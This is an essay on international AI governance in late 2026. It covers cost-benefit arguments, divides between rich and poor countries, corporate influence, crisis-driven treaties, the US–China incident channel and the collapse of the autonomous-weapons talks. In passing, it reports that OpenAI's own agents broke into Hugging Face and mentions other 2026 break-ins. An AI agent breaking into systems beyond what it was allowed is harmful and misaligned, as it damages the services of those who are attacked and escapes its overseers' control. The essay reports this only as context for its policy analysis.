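The United States has about 340 million people, so a precaution that reduced the chance of human extinction by one in 1,000 would save 340,000 Americans in expectation. At a cost of $100 billion, that is about $290,000 per life, while American agencies typically value preventing a death at more than $10 million. The precaution would be worth taking even if the government counted only American lives. A government that declines it either doubts the figures or expects a rival to cancel out the benefit by training the same model.

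Free riding is more likely among countries with no frontier developers. A country that stayed outside a treaty could attract data centres from countries that joined, and would bear only a small part of the added danger. Members could prevent this by refusing to sell it chips, which is why the MIRI draft includes a rule against such sales.

### Different stakes in rich and poor countries

Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, a charity that supports the United Nations, told the podcast host Mark Leon Goldberg that governments agree AI carries risks but differ widely on what they are. Many Western governments and campaigners at first treated AI mainly as a threat to human rights, while many poorer countries wanted to discuss how to get the technology and use it for development. Dwan, who worked on the negotiation of the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement, recalls that developing countries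 asked whether "safety" was a way to deny them access, and that some suspected a repeat of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

These countries could accept every Western forecast and still have different priorities. A country with too few doctors may gain more from a good medical model than Britain would, and it has fewer computer-run services for a rogue agent to disrupt. Research into audits or licences won't remove this difference in stakes.

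In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that many governments had not grasped that AI mattered. He points to an American plan to sort countries into three tiers, with only the first getting unlimited access to the best chips. He thinks India should have contested its place in the second tier and the European Union should have protested that the plan divided its members. He takes their weak reaction as a sign that their diplomats weren't paying attention. They may be paying more attention after the incidents of 2026, but Leicht expects governments to change what they want each time they recognize AI's importance, which makes earlier bargains harder to keep.

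The division between rich and poor countries explains slow progress at the UN better than the deadlock over frontier AI. No poor country could veto a deal between the United States and China. Dwan sees more agreement than before on the need to manage risks. Poorer countries matter more once a treaty depends on them to stop buying or reselling chips, because they will want something in return, most obviously access to safe models.

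### Companies and their governments

In *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, written for Just Security before the EU had finished its AI Act, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman argues that the companies and countries best able to restrain AI have the least interest in doing so, while those that most want restraint have little power. One reason is that research has moved into industry. Universities released most machine-learning models in 2014, but by 2022 companies released all but three of the dozens that Stanford researchers considered significant.

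Wilkinson and colleagues add that companies far outspend governments. The EU allocated €1 billion to implementing and enforcing its AI Act, while an estimate from the end of 2025 put the largest cloud companies' capital spending for 2026 at $527 billion. This comparison exaggerates the problem, since a regulator doesn't need to spend as much as the companies it oversees. It does need enough money to hire people who understand the models, and many regulators can't match the companies' salaries.

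Companies also try to influence the rules directly. The digital industry's reported spending on lobbying in Brussels grew by more than 50% in four years, to $175 million in 2025. Spending alone doesn't show that lobbying works, but France and Germany, citing their competitiveness, succeeded in weakening the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

The events of September 2026 fit Chesterman's account badly. The heads of several leading companies endorsed Amodei's plan to pace AI development, and the president rejected it. Chesterman would suspect the companies of hoping for favorable rules that raise their competitors' costs, and he may be right. But industry pressure can't fully explain why the government rejected a restraint that its largest AI companies say they would accept.

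A government can also change motives quickly when it decides to. According to Chesterman, China's campaign against its technology companies from 2020 to 2023 wiped trillions of dollars off their value, a cost Beijing was willing to bear. He proposes an international AI agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would share the benefits of AI with countries that promised not to turn it into a weapon. He admits that AI is harder to define than nuclear technology and easier to hide, and that the nuclear agency's founders had the example of Hiroshima. The break-ins of 2026 are alarming but not comparable to Hiroshima.

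### Timing, and whether it takes a crisis

Leicht's strongest argument is that governments keep changing their minds about AI while diplomats are still negotiating. The EU AI Act began as a technical law about consumer products. When AI became politically important, ministers reopened compromises that their officials had already reached, and the law almost failed. If there is a 30% chance each year that a leading government changes its priorities, a bargain that takes one year to negotiate has a 70% chance of surviving, while one that takes five years has a 17% chance.

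He concludes that meaningful agreement in advance is nearly impossible, and expects governments to react to particular emergencies with narrow deals. One of his precedents is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, signed when Britain could no longer afford to compete in building warships and the United States had little need for more. He thinks the most useful model may be the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme, which dealt with one danger from one country. China and Russia supported it and Iran mostly complied, but it did not last.

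Wilkinson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They point out that the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 led to international conventions on nuclear safety, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to stricter rules for banks. They want governments to prepare for an AI crisis by drafting treaties, giving AI safety institutes emergency powers and setting up private channels between rivals.

Preventive treaties are rare, but in 1995 governments banned blinding laser weapons before any army had put them into wide use. This was easier than limiting AI would be, because blinding lasers were not very important to anyone's defence. Crises also have a mixed record of producing agreements. Wilkinson and colleagues cite COVID-19 as a cautionary example, and five years after governments decided to negotiate a pandemic treaty, it is not yet open for signature.

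A crisis can also make rivals trust each other less. Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC in November that any AI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models". This is wrong, since OpenAI has admitted that its own agents broke into Hugging Face. After a worse attack, a government that believed him might speed up its AI programme instead of negotiating.

The Hugging Face breach was a small test of the crisis theory. About two months after OpenAI's disclosure, the United States and China announced their channel for reporting serious incidents, though the breach may not have caused this. After Chernobyl, governments similarly agreed within five months to notify each other of nuclear accidents, but took another eight years to agree on a reactor safety convention. If AI follows the same path, states will agree on better warnings after the first crisis and on limits much later.

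Waiting for a crisis doesn't remove the need to agree on measures either. Leicht wants short, modular proposals "in the drawer", because leaders in an emergency meeting will use whatever is available. They would have no time to work out whether a licence is better than a cap. People who fear a catastrophe that kills everyone also can't rely on waiting, because nobody would be left to learn from it.

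### What governments have agreed by December 2026

The agreements reached so far are easier to compare by asking whether each one names a policy instrument, whether it imposes a duty, and whether anyone can check that governments comply.

| Agreement | Instrument or rule | Duty | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit declarations, 2023–2026 | None | None that binds | None |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | None | None | None |
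| US–China incident channel | Warnings about serious incidents | To warn, above an unpublished threshold | None announced |
| Shenzhen understanding | Human involvement in military decisions | Unwritten | None announced |

At the 2023 Bletchley summit, 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognised in a declaration that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. The declaration committed them to little beyond further cooperation. The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration of 2025. In February 2026, dozens of countries, including the United States and China, endorsed another declaration in New Delhi, which also imposed no binding duties. Leicht thinks Britain lost control of the summits because more governments began to care about AI and did not share Britain's focus on safety.

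The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue as a forum for exchanging views on civilian AI, alongside a scientific panel that assesses the evidence. The first dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026. Such meetings may narrow disagreements about facts, but they were not meant to set limits on AI. G20 leaders do not meet in Miami until mid-December.

The incident channel is more specific, because it is for the two governments to warn each other of serious incidents. Each could sometimes tell if the other had failed to do so, because the victim of an attack might find out about it anyway. But the governments have not published a definition of "serious", which Liu Chong's common vocabulary could help to provide.

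The Shenzhen understanding is weaker than it sounds. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026) reports that Bessent called it one of the main achievements of the trip. By his account, the presidents agreed that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". These rules differ because a human can decide on a major action without deciding on each strike within it, as when a commander launches 1,000 drones and lets them choose their own targets for an hour.

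No written statement after the talks mentioned the agreement, according to VOA. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had urged the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That wording could also cover civilian AI. Nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The 2024 agreement between Xi and Biden on human control of nuclear weapons was narrower but much clearer about what it ruled out.

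Apart from the Council of Europe's convention, which is not yet in force, none of these agreements is a treaty. They show that rivals can agree on a principle within days when they have to give up little, but not whether either government would accept a rule that required it to give up more.

### Autonomous weapons: a test with rules on the table

Talks on autonomous weapons can help show whether states lack workable measures or the political will to adopt them, because diplomats have had concrete rules to consider for years. An autonomous weapon can find, choose and attack a target without human intervention. Since 2014 governments have discussed such weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision.

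By December 2025 a group of government experts had a detailed draft, set out in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). Among other things, it would:

- ban the use of autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack nobody can anticipate and limit as the laws of war require
- have states limit the types of target, the area, the length of an operation and the number of attacks
- require human intervention before a weapon could significantly change the parameters of its own mission
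- have states make sure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time
- have states review the legality of their own weapons before using them

The experts adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. They dropped some of the rules to reach consensus. The United States and Russia forced out a requirement that humans review targets selected by AI, according to the *Washington Post* article summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. But the final report kept a definition of the weapons, several prohibitions and the principle that humans must exercise judgement and control.

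In November the convention's members met in Geneva to decide what to do with it. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed over the week. He works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, but his account is the most detailed available:

1. A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Thursday evening, delegates had put brackets around the main provisions and suggested "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate".
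3. On Friday and overnight, the majority gave up the demand for a protocol and then any promise that the result would be binding.
4. At around two on Saturday morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts.
5. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

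The members therefore agreed to two more years of talks without committing to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

In September, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons and that it had seen no convincing case for more restrictions. American delegates wanted several more years to work out how the laws of war apply and when a modified weapon needs a new review. The December draft left states to check their own compliance. A foreign inspector watching a drone can't tell whether it waited for a human's approval, and a software update could remove that step overnight.

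But these doubts don't explain the outcome very well. France said it could accept a mandate to negotiate even though it listed four technical matters that still needed work, including how to test the weapons and how to hold people accountable. Governments often begin talks with such matters unsettled. In their September statements, neither Russia nor the United States mentioned the difficulty of detecting violations. Russia did say that autonomous weapons have big advantages and that each state should choose its own form of human control.

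The overnight session also happened to test whether Russia's doubts were sincere, and it showed that Russia was unwilling to make any commitment. The majority gave up one demand after another, and Russia kept objecting until nothing in the text bound it. Its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

The American position is less clear. Diplomats told the *Guardian* that the Russians had stalled in bad faith while the Americans looked for a statement everyone could accept, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*. But the United States also opposed binding rules, in the same week that its president agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions. It apparently objected less to the principle than to being legally bound by it.

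Some governments may also have risked little by supporting a treaty. China reportedly supported or was open to a new protocol, but a government can safely support a proposal it expects others to block. The reports also disagree about Europe. RBC-Ukraine lists Britain, France and Germany as opponents of a binding law, yet says that European and NATO states were ready to support a protocol.

Because the talks required consensus, Russia's resistance was decisive. More than 100 states wanted new law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), and under a two-thirds rule the votes of 86 of the 128 states would have been enough to open negotiations. Supporters could also negotiate elsewhere, as governments did in the 1990s to ban landmines, though the United States, Russia and China never joined that ban. A weapons treaty without those three could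 still protect some civilians, but an AI treaty without the United States and China would leave out nearly every frontier developer.

### Measures and will across the cases

The table compares this result with earlier cases.

| Case | Were the measures settled? | Did the most important states want a limit? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone, 1985–1987 | No, governments disagreed about sprays and factories | The United States did | Binding limits within about two years |
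| Nuclear tests, 1958–1963 | Not for underground tests | Yes, at least above ground | Ban on all but underground tests |
| Shipping emissions, 2023–2026 | Largely, in a draft approved by a majority | The United States and large oil exporters opposed it | No binding rules yet |
| Autonomous weapons, 2014–2026 | Partly, in a detailed draft | Russia and the United States opposed binding rules | Two more years of talks |

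The most important states reached a limit when they wanted one, even though they disagreed about measures, but draft rules were not enough when a powerful state opposed a limit. Disagreement about measures can still narrow a limit, as it did in the nuclear case, where the dispute over inspections kept underground tests out of the ban.

Four cases can't establish a rule, and these four are among the best known, so they may be unusual. None involved a technology that two rivals both thought might decide which of them would dominate the other. Historians can also easily infer what a government wanted from the result. If the ozone talks had failed, they might now say that the United States never wanted limits.

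Political will also depends partly on the measures available. The United States supported cutting CFCs partly because substitutes were in prospect, and governments could accept a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere partly because they could detect violations from far away. A cheap and reliable way to check on AI training might likewise make some governments want a limit they now reject.
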